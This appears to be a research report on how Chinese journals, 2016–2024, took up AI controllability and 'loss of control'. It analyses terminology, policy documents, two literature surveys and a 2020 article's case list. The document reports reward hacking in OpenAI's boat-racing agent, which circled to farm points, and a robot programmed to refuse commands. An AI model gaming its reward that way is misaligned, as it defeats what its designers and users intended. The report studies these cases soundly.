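# How Concerns about Controlling AI Spread through Chinese Engineering and Industry Journals, 2016–2024

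## The Chinese terms for AI control and the journals that use them

Between 2016 and 2024, Chinese journals of engineering, electric power, vehicles, defence and technical standards began to publish articles about keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under control. Novelists, AI researchers and philosophers abroad had long asked whether people could direct or stop a machine more capable than themselves, and some Chinese authors adopted their examples and vocabulary. Others used much the same words for different problems, such as keeping a power grid stable or preventing foreign suppliers from cutting off the country's chips.

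Tracing how far the concern spread requires telling these articles apart, which their vocabulary makes hard. Most of the discussion uses four terms.

### The four terms

The broadest term is 安全 (anquan), which covers both safety, or protection from accidents, and security, or protection from attack. In June 2019 a national committee of experts asked developers to 高度关注人工智能系统的安全. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy into English, renders this as "Pay close attention to the safety/security of AI systems", with a slash to keep both meanings.

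Other translators do choose between "safety" and "security", but not always the same way. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of a 2025 national standard on generative AI (AI that produces text and images), mostly uses "safety", because the translators judged that the drafters were thinking more of accidents and unforeseen problems than of sabotage. The drafters' own English title uses "security". For a draft AI law, the CSET translator chose between the two words case by case. None of these choices is wrong, but someone who searches the English versions for "AI safety" will find or miss the same Chinese word depending on who translated it.

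可控 (kekong) means controllable. The 2019 committee wrote that 人工智能系统应不断提升透明性、可解释性、可靠性、可控性, which DigiChina translates as "AI systems should continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability". The word doesn't specify who holds control, which could be the operator, the manufacturer, a regulator or the state. Control engineers also have a mathematical definition of controllability that predates this debate, which matters for the articles on power grids and vehicles.

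Adding 自主 (zizhu) to 可控 (kekong) gives 自主可控, "independently controllable", which describes technology whose supply and know-how a country holds itself, regardless of how the system behaves. Xi Jinping used the term in a typical way at a Politburo study session in April 2025. According to the official report, *坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, he called on the country to 构建自主可控、协同运行的人工智能基础软硬件系统. Lingua Sinica's *Self-controlled AI system* translates this as "construct a self-controlled, collaboratively operational AI foundation software and hardware system", which in English sounds like an AI in charge of itself. The site explains that the aim is independence from foreign suppliers. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the editors likewise stress the need for better domestic chips and software.

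自主 also means "autonomous" in the robotics sense. The *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017), issued by China's cabinet, the State Council (国务院), uses 自主无人系统 for unmanned systems that act on their own and 我国自主的自动驾驶平台 for a self-driving platform that belongs to China. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) explains that translators usually render a related slogan, 自主创新, as "indigenous innovation" and sometimes as "independent innovation."

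*自主可控硬件性能需求与关键技术分析*, by 董, a company author, uses the term "Autonomous and Controllable Hardware" in its English title. It covers chips, sensors, firmware and graphics drivers, and does not discuss how to switch off robots. 杨 (2024), in *我国电子信息产业链自主可控能力评价研究*, measured 自主可控 by scoring China's electronics supply chain on independence, control and competitiveness, and found that the overall score was rising while control lagged behind the other two. "Control" there means an industry's hold on its own supply chain.

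失控 (shikong) joins the characters for "lose" and "control". It is an everyday word, as in 汽车失控了, "the car went out of control". The same word appears in 人工智能可能失控, "AI may go out of control". The grammar does not require a person who has lost control, so the word can describe anything from a robot arm that swings the wrong way until somebody cuts the power to a system that nobody can direct or stop. English-language writers on AI risk generally mean the latter by "loss of control". The Chinese think-tank expert who warned of humans losing control over AI in the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* seems to have meant the same.

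### What "safe and controllable" can mean

Chinese statements on AI often combine 安全 ("safe") and 可控 ("controllable") in the stock phrase 安全可控 (anquan kekong). Authors use it in at least four ways.

安全可控 can be about preventing accidents. The 2019 committee made it the fifth principle, and the text underneath reads like a list of engineering requirements. It calls for systems that people can audit, supervise and trace, with more robustness and more 抗干扰性. This last term literally means "resistance to interference", which would cover a noisy sensor as well as an intruder. DigiChina translates it as "tamper-resistance", which shifts the emphasis from accidents towards attacks.

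The danger of a chatbot may lie in what it writes. The 2025 standard covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, and it lists 31 kinds of risk. A company may not collect data from a source if a sample contains more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" information, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. The project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchanges. Two gave only general statements about government policy. The third, Alibaba's Qwen3, recommended some exchanges along with government-sponsored initiatives.

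China Media Project concludes that political control comes first in the official idea of AI safety. It disagrees with Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who see Chinese thinking moving closer to international worries about catastrophic risk. Singer cited a safety pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. The project replies that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the content standards. That is a fair warning, but the overlap shows only that the same companies use "safety" to refer to both political control and catastrophic risk.

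The 2025 standard grew out of a technical document of February 2024. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, writes in *AI Policy in China* that this document advised companies to watch for long-term risks such as deception and self-replication. The first draft of the national standard, three months later, did not specify those risks. Concerns about both long-term risks and content were present in the drafting process, but those about content were more firmly established.

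安全可控 is also used of domestic supply, where the behaviour of AI is not at issue. *信息安全技术 信息技术产品安全可控评价指标 第4部分:办公套件* (2018) is a national standard for rating how 安全可控 office software is, and a companion part covers operating systems. Presumably the buyer wants to know who else can control the product and its supply. Xi used the phrase in a similar setting when he instructed a national cybersecurity campaign to give 安全可控 and open innovation equal weight. The instruction is listed in 四川大学党委宣传部's *党的十八大以来习近平总书记关于网信工作的重要论述选编* (2019), a Sichuan University collection. It makes most sense if 安全可控 tends towards excluding foreign technology.

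Foreign readers usually have a fourth sense in mind, human command, in which a person stays in charge and can overrule or stop the machine. Defence authors apply it to commanders and weapons. By 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, was also using it. Ng reports that the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework of that year discusses AI becoming uncontrollable in the future.

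An author can mean two of these at once. Readers can rarely tell which are meant from the phrase alone, but they often can from what is being controlled, such as a machine, an answer, a supply chain or a weapon.

### The official wording, 2017 to 2019

The State Council released its AI plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), was available by 1 August. The plan lists possible harms to employment, law and social ethics, privacy and international norms, then gives the instruction to 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展. The Berlin institute MERICS translates this in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* as "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI". Here "controllable" describes the development of AI, which is a matter for planners. In a later passage, the State Council wanted China to lead in theory, hold the high ground in technology and be safe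 and controllable in application (应用上安全可控). The section on supervision repeats the aim of keeping AI's development within a safe and controllable range, with jobs as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one.

The plan contains little about machines escaping human control, and the word 失控 ("loss of control") does not appear in it. The State Council came closest when it called for international research on 机器人异化 ("robot alienation"), a term it did not explain. The plan does use the phrase 人在回路 ("human in the loop"), which elsewhere refers to a safeguard, but here it is part of research on making combined human and machine systems more capable.

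Xi used the formula on 31 October 2018, at an earlier Politburo study session on AI, where the Peking University professor Gao Wen gave the lecture. One purpose of such sessions is to send signals to lower officials. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the state news agency's report, Xi called on officials to analyse and prevent potential risks and "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". This time the formula applied to AI itself. The preceding words concern the people's interests and national security, which may be why the translators wrote "secure" with no slash. In the same speech Xi wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", which expresses the idea of 自主可控 without using the term.

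On 17 June 2019 the expert committee, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, published *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), eight governance principles for "responsible AI". The opening keeps the three adjectives in 确保人工智能安全可靠可控 ("ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable"), and the fifth principle finally applies "controllable" to the AI system itself. The committee had collected suggestions online and consulted experts. Its seven members included executives of the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii, according to MERICS. In the eighth principle the committee asked for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, again without using the word 失控 ("loss of control"). For English readers, *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019), in the state newspaper China Daily, applied "controllable" to the use of AI, in the phrase "safe, controllable and responsible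 use".

Much of this language spread by copying. The phrase 形成人工智能安全评估和管控能力, on building the capacity to assess and manage AI 安全, appears word for word in both the 2017 plan and the fifth principle. The Education Ministry (教育部) plan for universities, *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018), opens with the first sentence of the State Council's plan. An engineer who puts 安全可控 in the first paragraph of an article may just be copying too.

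### How Chinese journals work

Every Chinese journal has a supervising body (主管单位) and a sponsor that runs it (主办单位). These may be ministries, academies, universities, professional societies or state companies, and they are a fair guide to who reads the journal. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, publishes 中国工程科学 (Strategic Study of CAE) and the English-language *Engineering*. The *Journal of Engineering Studies*, which has a web address at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, examines engineering from the perspective of other disciplines. It published *在体系再造中实现科技自立自强* (高, 2023), an essay by a Tsinghua management scholar on national self-reliance in science and technology. Many power, vehicle and defence journals belong to the industry they cover or to its ministry, and their authors often work there too.

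Readers find most of these articles through China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language journal articles. Two more selective indexes are the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI) and the Chinese Science Citation Database (CSCD), which covers the natural sciences and engineering. Both select whole journals, and inclusion in either raises a journal's standing. CNKI includes far more, trade magazines among them, so counting articles there can give quite a different picture of what engineers are reading than counting only those in one index.

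Research themes often come from the state. The State Council's plan called for research on the law, ethics and social effects of AI, and the Education Ministry passed the plan's aims on to universities. MERICS found that the National Social Science Fund, China's largest public fund for the social sciences, has paid for some of the AI ethics research at the two state academies. Leaders' speeches can also become a research topic, as in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略* (杨, 2024), an article devoted to Xi's statements about AI. But MERICS warns against treating all Chinese scholarship on the subject as the state's work, since many scholars pursue these questions on their own initiative.

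A commissioned theme can also bring together articles on different subjects. In 2021, 中国工程科学 ran a group of articles under the heading 新一代人工智能安全与自主可控发展战略研究, a strategic study of the 安全 and independent control of new-generation AI. One of them, *我国人工智能核心软硬件发展战略研究* (高, 符 and colleagues, 2021), is about building up domestic AI chips and software. Part of the heading could reasonably be translated as "AI safety", but this article is about industrial policy.

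The same journal has published foreign lessons in a column called 他山之石, "stones from other hills", after an old saying about using such stones to polish one's own jade. *国外ICT供应链安全管理研究及建议* (倪, 陈 and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in that column, describes how the United States, the European Union and Russia protect their information technology supply chains, and draws advice for China. Its lessons on 安全 concern suppliers.

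A core AI venue is a journal or conference read mainly by AI researchers. Sectoral journals, which are written for one industry or profession, fall outside that group, as do general engineering journals, engineering-policy journals and periodicals on standards. A journal is classified by its readers, regardless of its authors' jobs. AI scientists also publish outside core AI venues. For example, *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展* (吴, 黄 and 龚, 2020) reviewed Chinese AI ethics principles and research on governance technology for *Engineering*. The article brought the subject to engineers, which is a kind of spread, but it is weaker evidence of interest among engineers than an article by a grid operator would be.

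*Acta Automatica Sinica* (自动化学报) is harder to classify because it publishes on automation as well as AI. For example, *智能网联无人系统云控制平台的关键理论与技术* (夏, 刘 and colleagues, 2026) covers cloud control of connected unmanned vehicles and machines. Counting the journal as core is safer, because a concept that appears there has not spread far.

### What counts as evidence of diffusion

Diffusion is the movement of a case or concept into a new literature. The clearest evidence of it is a citation. If an article cites a foreign book, readers can compare the two and see what the author kept. The citation proves that the author knew of the book but little more, since the author may have cited it for show.

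A translated term can be nearly as good evidence of borrowing if its use is unusual enough. 对齐 (duiqi) is the ordinary Chinese word for lining things up, such as text on a page. Some Chinese authors now use it for making an AI system's goals fit what people intend or value, a use they very likely took from the English "alignment". 可控 (kekong, "controllable") is weaker evidence because engineers, officials and the people who rate office software all had their own reasons to use it.

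Authors also retell foreign cases, with or without a footnote. A Chinese think tank's AI security white paper, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), covers worries about AI from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. Such names and dates plainly come from outside China, but they don't show how an engineer learned of them, which may have been through a Chinese newspaper. When two articles share the same wrong date or garbled anecdote, though, one author probably copied the other, or both used the same source.

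If a power engineer wrote in 2020 that AI on the grid must be 安全可控 ("safe and controllable"), the phrase would be very weak evidence that the engineer had been reading about superintelligence. The engineer could also have taken it from the State Council's plan or a control-theory textbook, or used it out of worry about imported chips. The phrase is about as likely to appear whether or not the foreign idea had arrived.

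An article with no foreign references may still draw on foreign ideas. Chinese policy documents rarely have footnotes, and an author who picked up a foreign idea from one of them may cite only that document.

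## What two surveys of Chinese journal articles found

A single article can show how one author came across a foreign idea, but finding out how many others did requires surveying many articles. Two researchers in Finland have done this for AI ethics. Junhua Zhu of the University of Turku read 262 Chinese articles, and Nan Jiang of the University of Helsinki used a language model to classify 844. Engineers wrote few of the articles in either collection, so the surveys mostly describe what other Chinese scholars were saying about AI while engineers were taking up the subject.

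### Zhu's 262 articles

Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, searched CNKI for 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics") in CSSCI-listed social-science journals from 2011 to 2020 and found 328 articles. Zhu excluded 55 as irrelevant after checking titles, abstracts and keywords, and another 11 after reading them in full. Zhu then read the remaining 262 line by line and labelled the ethical issues, real cases, guidelines and proposed solutions in each, along with the authors' genders and institutions.

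Privacy was the most common issue, with a count of 99, ahead of equality (95) and threats to human agency (88). Agency is the category closest to loss of control, but it is broad. It includes both what happens if AI reaches a "singularity", the point at which machines far outstrip people, and whether someone can marry an AI, so the count of 88 can't be read as 88 articles about control.

"Security" (50) is just as mixed. Most of the issues Zhu put there were malfunctions when people work with AI, but nearly half of the labels concerned national security, including arms races and deepfakes made by terrorists or hostile foreign powers. It looks very much as if the English heading combines the two meanings of 安全 (anquan). "Autonomy" (42) refers to people's independence, as when older adults with a robot companion see less of other people.

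Some writers on more advanced AI held that humans must stay at the centre, while others argued that Chinese tradition gives humans no such special place. Song Bing, for example, traces a more relaxed Chinese attitude towards AI as a moral agent to Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism. Zeng Yi, the lead author of the Beijing AI Principles, told an interviewer that human-centred principles would be quite inappropriate if AI systems became conscious or became moral agents, and that people would have to change as well. Someone who thinks this way may take superintelligence seriously without wanting to keep it under human command. Zhu doubts that the Chinese public shares the relaxed attitude Song describes, or at least thinks nobody has shown that it does, because studies of online opinion conflict.

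Of the 262 articles, 110 cited at least one ethical guideline. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, was cited most often, in 43 articles, followed by the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, in 40. Thirty-seven articles cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The Chinese expert committee's 2019 governance principles were cited in 21. Zhu found that most authors cited guidelines as standards to follow or as good examples. Asimov's laws are an odd choice for this, because many of his stories are about the laws going wrong. A few authors were more detached. Yin and Fang, for instance, treated the EU guidelines as part of a European effort to set international standards.

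Asimov was also popular outside the journals. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) analysed 395 articles about AI ethics on the social media platform WeChat and found that they cited his Three Laws more often than any other principles.

Zhu found proposals in 166 articles. The most common were structural reforms such as ethics committees and algorithm audits (73), followed by legislation (69) and work on defining values (64). Technical solutions were less common (39) and included a suggestion to record the development of AI systems on a blockchain so that regulators could follow it. International cooperation was the least common (23). None of Zhu's nine categories is about keeping a person in charge of a machine or being able to switch it off. Structural reform may include some such ideas, but they were not common enough for Zhu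 to give them their own category.

### Foreign cases and missing Chinese ones

Fewer than half of the articles, 120, mentioned a real case. The most common was AlphaGo, which appeared in 28. This program, made by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, plays the board game Go and beat the champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, appeared in 19. Users soon had it posting racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Sophia, a talking humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, appeared in 15, mainly because Saudi Arabia made it a citizen in 2017.

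These are strange examples of AI out of control. AlphaGo did what its makers wanted. Zhu links it to fears about human agency, presumably because a machine had beaten people at a game that many thought needed human intuition. A government chose to give Sophia citizenship. Microsoft did lose control of Tay for a few hours, but could still turn it off. By contrast, only eight articles mentioned a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, and seven cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

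Zhu attributes the popularity of the top three to science fiction and heavy media coverage, which seems right. That also makes them poor evidence of how an idea travelled, since the AlphaGo matches were big news in China too.

When Zhu counted by company, Google had the most mentions (41), followed by Facebook (32), Microsoft (21), Hanson Robotics (15), Uber (10) and Amazon (9). Zhu calls all six foreign, though Hanson Robotics has its headquarters in Hong Kong. The Chinese companies on the list were ByteDance (8), the social-networking firm Momo (7) and the search company Baidu (5). Together they had 20 mentions, compared with 128 for the other six. The list omits companies with fewer than five mentions, so some Chinese companies may be missing, but it would take a great many of them to make up the difference.

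Plenty of Chinese examples were available. Zhu mentions the student Wei Zexi, who died after trying a cancer treatment advertised on Baidu, as well as headbands that monitored schoolchildren's brainwaves and China's first court case over facial recognition. Authors wrote even less about the government's own systems, such as social credit and surveillance cameras that recognise faces.

Zhu offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. Authors may avoid domestic scandals to stay out of trouble and to supply what officials call "positive energy". Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, complained in an essay that censors later removed that neither the public nor the government much welcomes intellectuals who criticise society. Alternatively, authors may be willing to write about domestic scandals, but journals may reject their articles. Zhu's sample can't show which explanation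 is right, because neither unwritten nor rejected articles appear in CNKI.

Chinese scandals did get attention elsewhere. In 2018 internet users attacked the AI company Megvii over a demonstration video of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions in class. Mao and Shi-Kupfer report that the Education Ministry then announced plans to regulate AI in schools. People could evidently criticise a Chinese company in public, with some effect. Researchers in AI ethics and governance also wrote 47.1 percent of the WeChat articles in that study, so one could test Zhu's explanations by comparing what the same scholars wrote on WeChat and in journals. If they discussed Megvii on WeChat but kept to AlphaGo in journals, the journals would be the likelier cause. The test would not be conclusive, because WeChat is censored too.

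Zhu doesn't consider that the WeChat authors may have picked up these cases from their foreign reading. Many of them cited American or European sources, and someone who learns about AI ethics from such sources will also learn about Tay and Cambridge Analytica. This probably explains part of the imbalance, but it can't explain the near absence of social credit, which foreign authors discuss often. Caution on somebody's part is a better explanation for that absence.

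The review's most important finding for engineering is that only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences. Zhu concludes that computer scientists, engineers and mathematicians were missing from the Chinese discussion of AI ethics. That conclusion is too strong, because the review searched social-science journals and was unlikely to find them there.

### Jiang's 844 articles

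For the master's thesis *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, Jiang (2025) searched CNKI for 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") together with either 伦理 (ethics) or 道德 (morality). The search covered science and engineering journals from CSCD as well as social-science journals from CSSCI. For comparison, Jiang collected English-language articles by authors at institutions in the EU.

The search returned 2,339 Chinese articles from 2015 to 2024, of which only 158 were in science journals. To keep the Chinese articles from far outnumbering the 879 European ones, Jiang kept only the top 30 percent of Chinese social-science articles, by CNKI's relevance ranking, in years that had 30 or more. After further checks, 598 European and 844 Chinese articles remained. The Chinese articles were distributed as follows.

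| Chinese articles in Jiang's collection | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science journals (CSCD) | 14 | 125 | 139 |
| Social-science journals (CSSCI) | 137 | 568 | 705 |

Jiang gave the full text of each article to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and asked it to answer Yes or No on whether the article discussed each of 29 topics. Jiang calls the share of articles with a Yes for a topic that topic's density.

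On these figures, Chinese authors wrote about "uncontrollability" more than European authors did, and in Europe the topic faded after 2019. "Severe harms", which covers physical and psychological injury and dangers such as lethal autonomous weapons, became more common in Chinese science journals. European authors put more weight on human oversight. Technical solutions became more popular in China, particularly among social scientists, while authors in science journals favoured them in both regions. Authors in Chinese science journals called for international cooperation more than Chinese social scientists did, which Jiang connects with American restrictions on advanced chips.

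If these results hold, worry about uncontrollable AI was widespread in Chinese journals, and by the 2020s people writing for scientists and engineers were discussing serious harm from such AI. But this conclusion depends heavily on how GPT-4o-mini interpreted the topics.

### What the classifier could and could not tell

Jiang wrote a definition for each topic but gave the model only the labels. The label for uncontrollability was 不可控性, the negative of 可控性 (kekongxing), "controllability". Jiang's thesis defines it as AI behaviour that goes beyond human understanding or control. Given only the word, the model could equally return Yes for an article containing the official phrase 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") and a warning that imported chips are not safe and controllable. Jiang's definition of another topic, "autonomy and agency", also includes uncontrollable behaviour, so the two definitions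 overlap.

Chinese literature has not defined 失控 (shikong, "loss of control") for AI either, according to *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risk terms from Tsinghua University. An article about a faulty sensor and an article about a rogue superintelligence could therefore both be marked "Yes".

The label for human oversight, 人工监督, has the opposite problem, because it sounds closer to "manual supervision". A Chinese author who wants people to stay in charge may well write 人在回路 ("human in the loop") instead, and it is unclear whether the model treated the two terms as equivalent. Jiang attributes the European preference for oversight to a dystopian tradition that distrusts power, and contrasts it with a Chinese tradition that trusts government. A simpler explanation is that the EU's guidelines require human oversight, and European authors write about their own rules.

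To check the model, Jiang classified 78 articles by hand, about ten for each combination of region, period and type of journal. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the model's Yes answers were right) with recall (how many of the true cases it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jiang accepted scores above 0.65 out of a possible 1. For the Chinese articles, 71.6 percent of the scores passed, and for the European ones, 74.1 percent. Scores usually failed because the model answered Yes too often. On public education, for instance, precision was as low as 0.14 with perfect recall, meaning the model found every true case but six out of seven of its Yes answers were wrong. Jiang suspects that it was counting passing mentions. Jiang dropped public education and two other topics from the analysis but kept uncontrollability.

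Jiang lists Chinese articles from 2020 to 2024, the ones most relevant to this report, among those the model handled worst. They make up 693 of the 844 articles, and their average F1 was 0.38 in both science and social science. That average is hard to reconcile with the overall pass rate, so it may cover only the problem topics. Even so, the thesis gives no reason to think the model did well on recent Chinese engineering articles.

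Jiang then tried to correct the model's errors, but the method used can't do that. Jiang counted each Yes as 1 and each No as 0, multiplied each answer by the share of sampled articles in that group that the model had got right on that topic, and turned every result of 0.5 or more back into a Yes. Suppose the model found uncontrollability in 300 articles and was right about six of the ten in the sample. Each Yes would become 0.6 and round back up to 1, so all 300 would remain Yes, including the mistakes. If the model had been right about only four of the ten, all 300 would have become No. A No always stays at 0, so the method can't recover cases the model missed.

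Ten articles are also a very small sample for deciding this. If a model is right about seven out of ten, its true accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Jiang acknowledges that more annotators and samples would help, and that the model's answers vary between runs.

Some of the comparisons rest on even less data. The rise of "severe harms" in Chinese science journals starts from 14 articles, so a single article moves the share by seven percentage points. The decline in European interest in uncontrollability starts from 23. The regional comparison also mixes different kinds of journal, since 55 percent of the European articles came from science journals, compared with 16 percent of the Chinese articles. If scientists and social scientists have different interests, some of the apparent difference between China and Europe is a difference between disciplines. Jiang's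 separate figures for the two kinds of journal avoid this problem, but they are based on fewer articles.

It is fairly safe to conclude that many Chinese articles on AI ethics at least touched on the difficulty of controlling AI. The changes over time and the gap with Europe are much less certain.

### Why the counts do not show growth among engineers

Of the 328 articles Zhu's search returned, 289 were from 2020, 36 from 2019 and only three from earlier years. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that interest grew eightfold from 2019 to 2020.

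Jiang's collection shows this can't be right. Even after the cuts, it contains 137 social-science articles from 2015 to 2019, while Zhu found 39 up to the end of 2019. Jiang searched for "morality" as well as "ethics", which may explain some of the difference but surely not all. *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势*, a survey of CSSCI articles on AI from 2017 to 2023, also dates the boom in Chinese AI research to 2018 and lists ethics among the main subjects. If so, Zhu should have found far more than three articles from before 2019.

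Zhu knew the numbers were unstable. The same search gave 332 results in July 2021 and many more in January 2022. A CNKI employee explained that journals sometimes send in their articles late or ask CNKI to delay putting them online. Such delays would reduce the number of articles from the most recent years and make growth look smaller, but they don't explain why older articles were missing. Zhu's sample mostly reflects 2020, and it can't show whether interest had been rising.

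Jiang's social-science totals are no better for this purpose, because of the 30 percent rule. That rule did not apply to the science articles, which rose from 14 in the first five years to 125 in the next five. This is the best sign in either survey that the subject was reaching scientific and technical journals, but it doesn't show how many engineers were writing about it. CSCD covers medicine as well as engineering, and 黎 and 寿 (2024), in *基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展*, found that research on the ethical risks of AI has long concentrated on education, medicine and psychology. Jiang also sorted articles by journal, not by the author's training, and philosophers do write for science journals. For example, Lu and Cui, who came from a school of Marxism and a philosophy department, published *Research progress and trend on the artificial intelligence ethics in China* (2022) in *Science & Technology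 Review*. They complained that Chinese work on AI ethics had become detached from practice.

The bigger difficulty is that relevant articles may not use the word "ethics". An engineer studying whether an operator can overrule an automatic system is likely to write about reliability, safety or control, and may never think of the question as ethics. Even authors who worry about the far future may choose another word. *人工智能风险研究* (王, 2020), an article on the dangers of strong AI in the *Journal of Engineering Studies*, has "risk" in its title and keywords but "ethics" in neither. Its abstract mentions the failure of ethical constraints, so whether a search finds the article depends on which fields are searched. Zhu saw a similar problem with authors who prefer 治理 ("governance").

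Engineers sometimes use the word "ethics," as in the title of *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, an article on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal site about the need for ethical supervision of AI. But articles like this are about AI policy in general. An "ethics" search is most likely to miss articles about a particular machine, many of which appear in trade periodicals indexed in neither CSSCI nor CSCD.

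Later counts from CNKI are larger but not much more helpful. *人工智能伦理的研究现状、前沿演进与治理对策* (韩, 2024) analysed 1,365 articles on AI ethics from 2014 to 2024. Jiang's search of just two selective indexes had returned 2,339 for almost the same years. CNKI is the larger database and should have yielded more, so their search or filtering methods must have differed greatly.

Some counts do cover risk or safety. 黎 and 寿 report that publications on AI's ethical risks grew slowly and then quickly between 2014 and 2024, both in China and abroad. Their Chinese abstract describes China's output as still catching up with the international level, but the English version describes it as "aligning" with that level. *基于CiteSpace的国内生成式人工智能研究可视化分析* (2025) covers 486 articles on generative AI from CNKI's core journals and names risk governance as one of three main themes, alongside the technology and its uses.

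*Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (2026), a proposal for new university courses, has the count that comes closest to the engineers' own vocabulary. It reports a sharp rise in recent years in papers on AI "security and safety" in CNKI and the international database Web of Science. However, it uses the phrase for both making AI safe and using AI to make other things safe, so the definition would cover a paper on cameras that spot workers without helmets as well as one on a system that nobody can switch off.

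## A 2020 engineering-studies article that catalogued foreign accidents as loss of control

Some of the articles that a search for "ethics" misses avoid the word on purpose. In August 2020 the *Journal of Engineering Studies* (工程研究) published Wang Yanyu's *人工智能风险研究*, which argued that Chinese scholars should stop treating the dangers of AI as a branch of ethics. Wang, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, wanted a separate field called "machine risk studies" (机器风险学). To show that the dangers were real, Wang listed dozens of incidents, most of them foreign, and classified five as 失控 (shikong, "loss of control").

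Thirty-six of the 52 references are to foreign sources, many of them news stories and press releases that Wang looked up online in June 2020. Readers can therefore trace several of the cases to Wang's sources, and from there to the people who investigated the accident or built the machine.

### Where loss of control fits among the risks

Wang sorts risks by source. Some come from the technology itself, because it is immature or keeps changing on its own. Others come from people misusing it. The rest arise when AI combines with another science. For example, software that can find unknown viruses also makes biological weapons easier to develop.

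The article then describes eight types: failure (失效), loss of control, attacks on digital security, the shaping of ideology, social harms such as fraud and deepfakes, military and national security risks, careless use of immature products, and the combination with other sciences. Failure means that a system makes a wrong decision while doing its set job, and Wang puts Tay and the fatal Tesla and Uber crashes in this group. Wang reserves loss of control for systems that can learn and evolve to some degree and that, without effective supervision, depart from their original goal and behave in unexpected ways.

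Most of the eight types involve people who do harm deliberately, and for these Wang relies heavily on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and several other organisations. The report divides threats into digital, physical and political security. Wang first summarises the political part as automated surveillance, persuasion and deception, but later describes the report as American and cites it for the claim that AI can shape a society's ideology and values. "Ideology" is a standard concern of Chinese officials, and by using the word Wang turns a report about misuse in general into a warning about one state steering opinion in another.

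The Oxford report was no help with loss of control, because its subject is deliberate misuse. For that, Wang had to look elsewhere.

### The five cases

Wang cites *Time* magazine for one case, the British tabloid *Mirror* for another, and a press release from a US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), for a third. Wang gives no citation for two other cases.

| Kind of loss of control | Case | Source cited |
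|---|---|---|
| Immature system | A robot kills a worker in a German car factory, 2015 | *Time* |
| Learned behaviour | An OpenAI program goes round in circles in a boat-racing game | None |
| Set up by people | Gordon Briggs programs a robot to refuse commands, 2015 | *Mirror* |
| Contest between person and machine | A Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Ethiopia, 2019 | None |
| Improper use | American share prices collapse for several minutes, 2010 | CFTC |

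In the German case, a robot seized a 22-year-old who was helping to install it and crushed the worker against a metal plate. Dockterman's *Time* story, *Robot Kills Man at Volkswagen Plant* (2015), also reported that the worker was inside the cage that normally separates such robots from people, and that Volkswagen blamed human error. Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany* quotes the company's spokesman to the same effect. Volkswagen had an interest in blaming human error, and prosecutors were still deciding whether to bring charges. But Wang leaves out the company's explanation and blames the immaturity of the AI, although the robot did programmed tasks and neither story offers evidence that AI was at fault.

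Wang adds, again without a source, that robots killed a dozen or so workers in Japan between 1987 and 2013 and disabled more than 7,000. Whatever the true figures, a factory robot of 1987 repeated the movements its engineers had given it. The American law professor Ryan Calo told Margarita Noriega in an interview after the German death that about one person a year dies in a robot accident in the United States. Calo thought the German death got so much attention because robots were on people's minds.

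The boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but the program still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The researchers called this "harmless and amusing" in a game, but concluded that people often can't specify exactly what they want and so reward something easier to measure.

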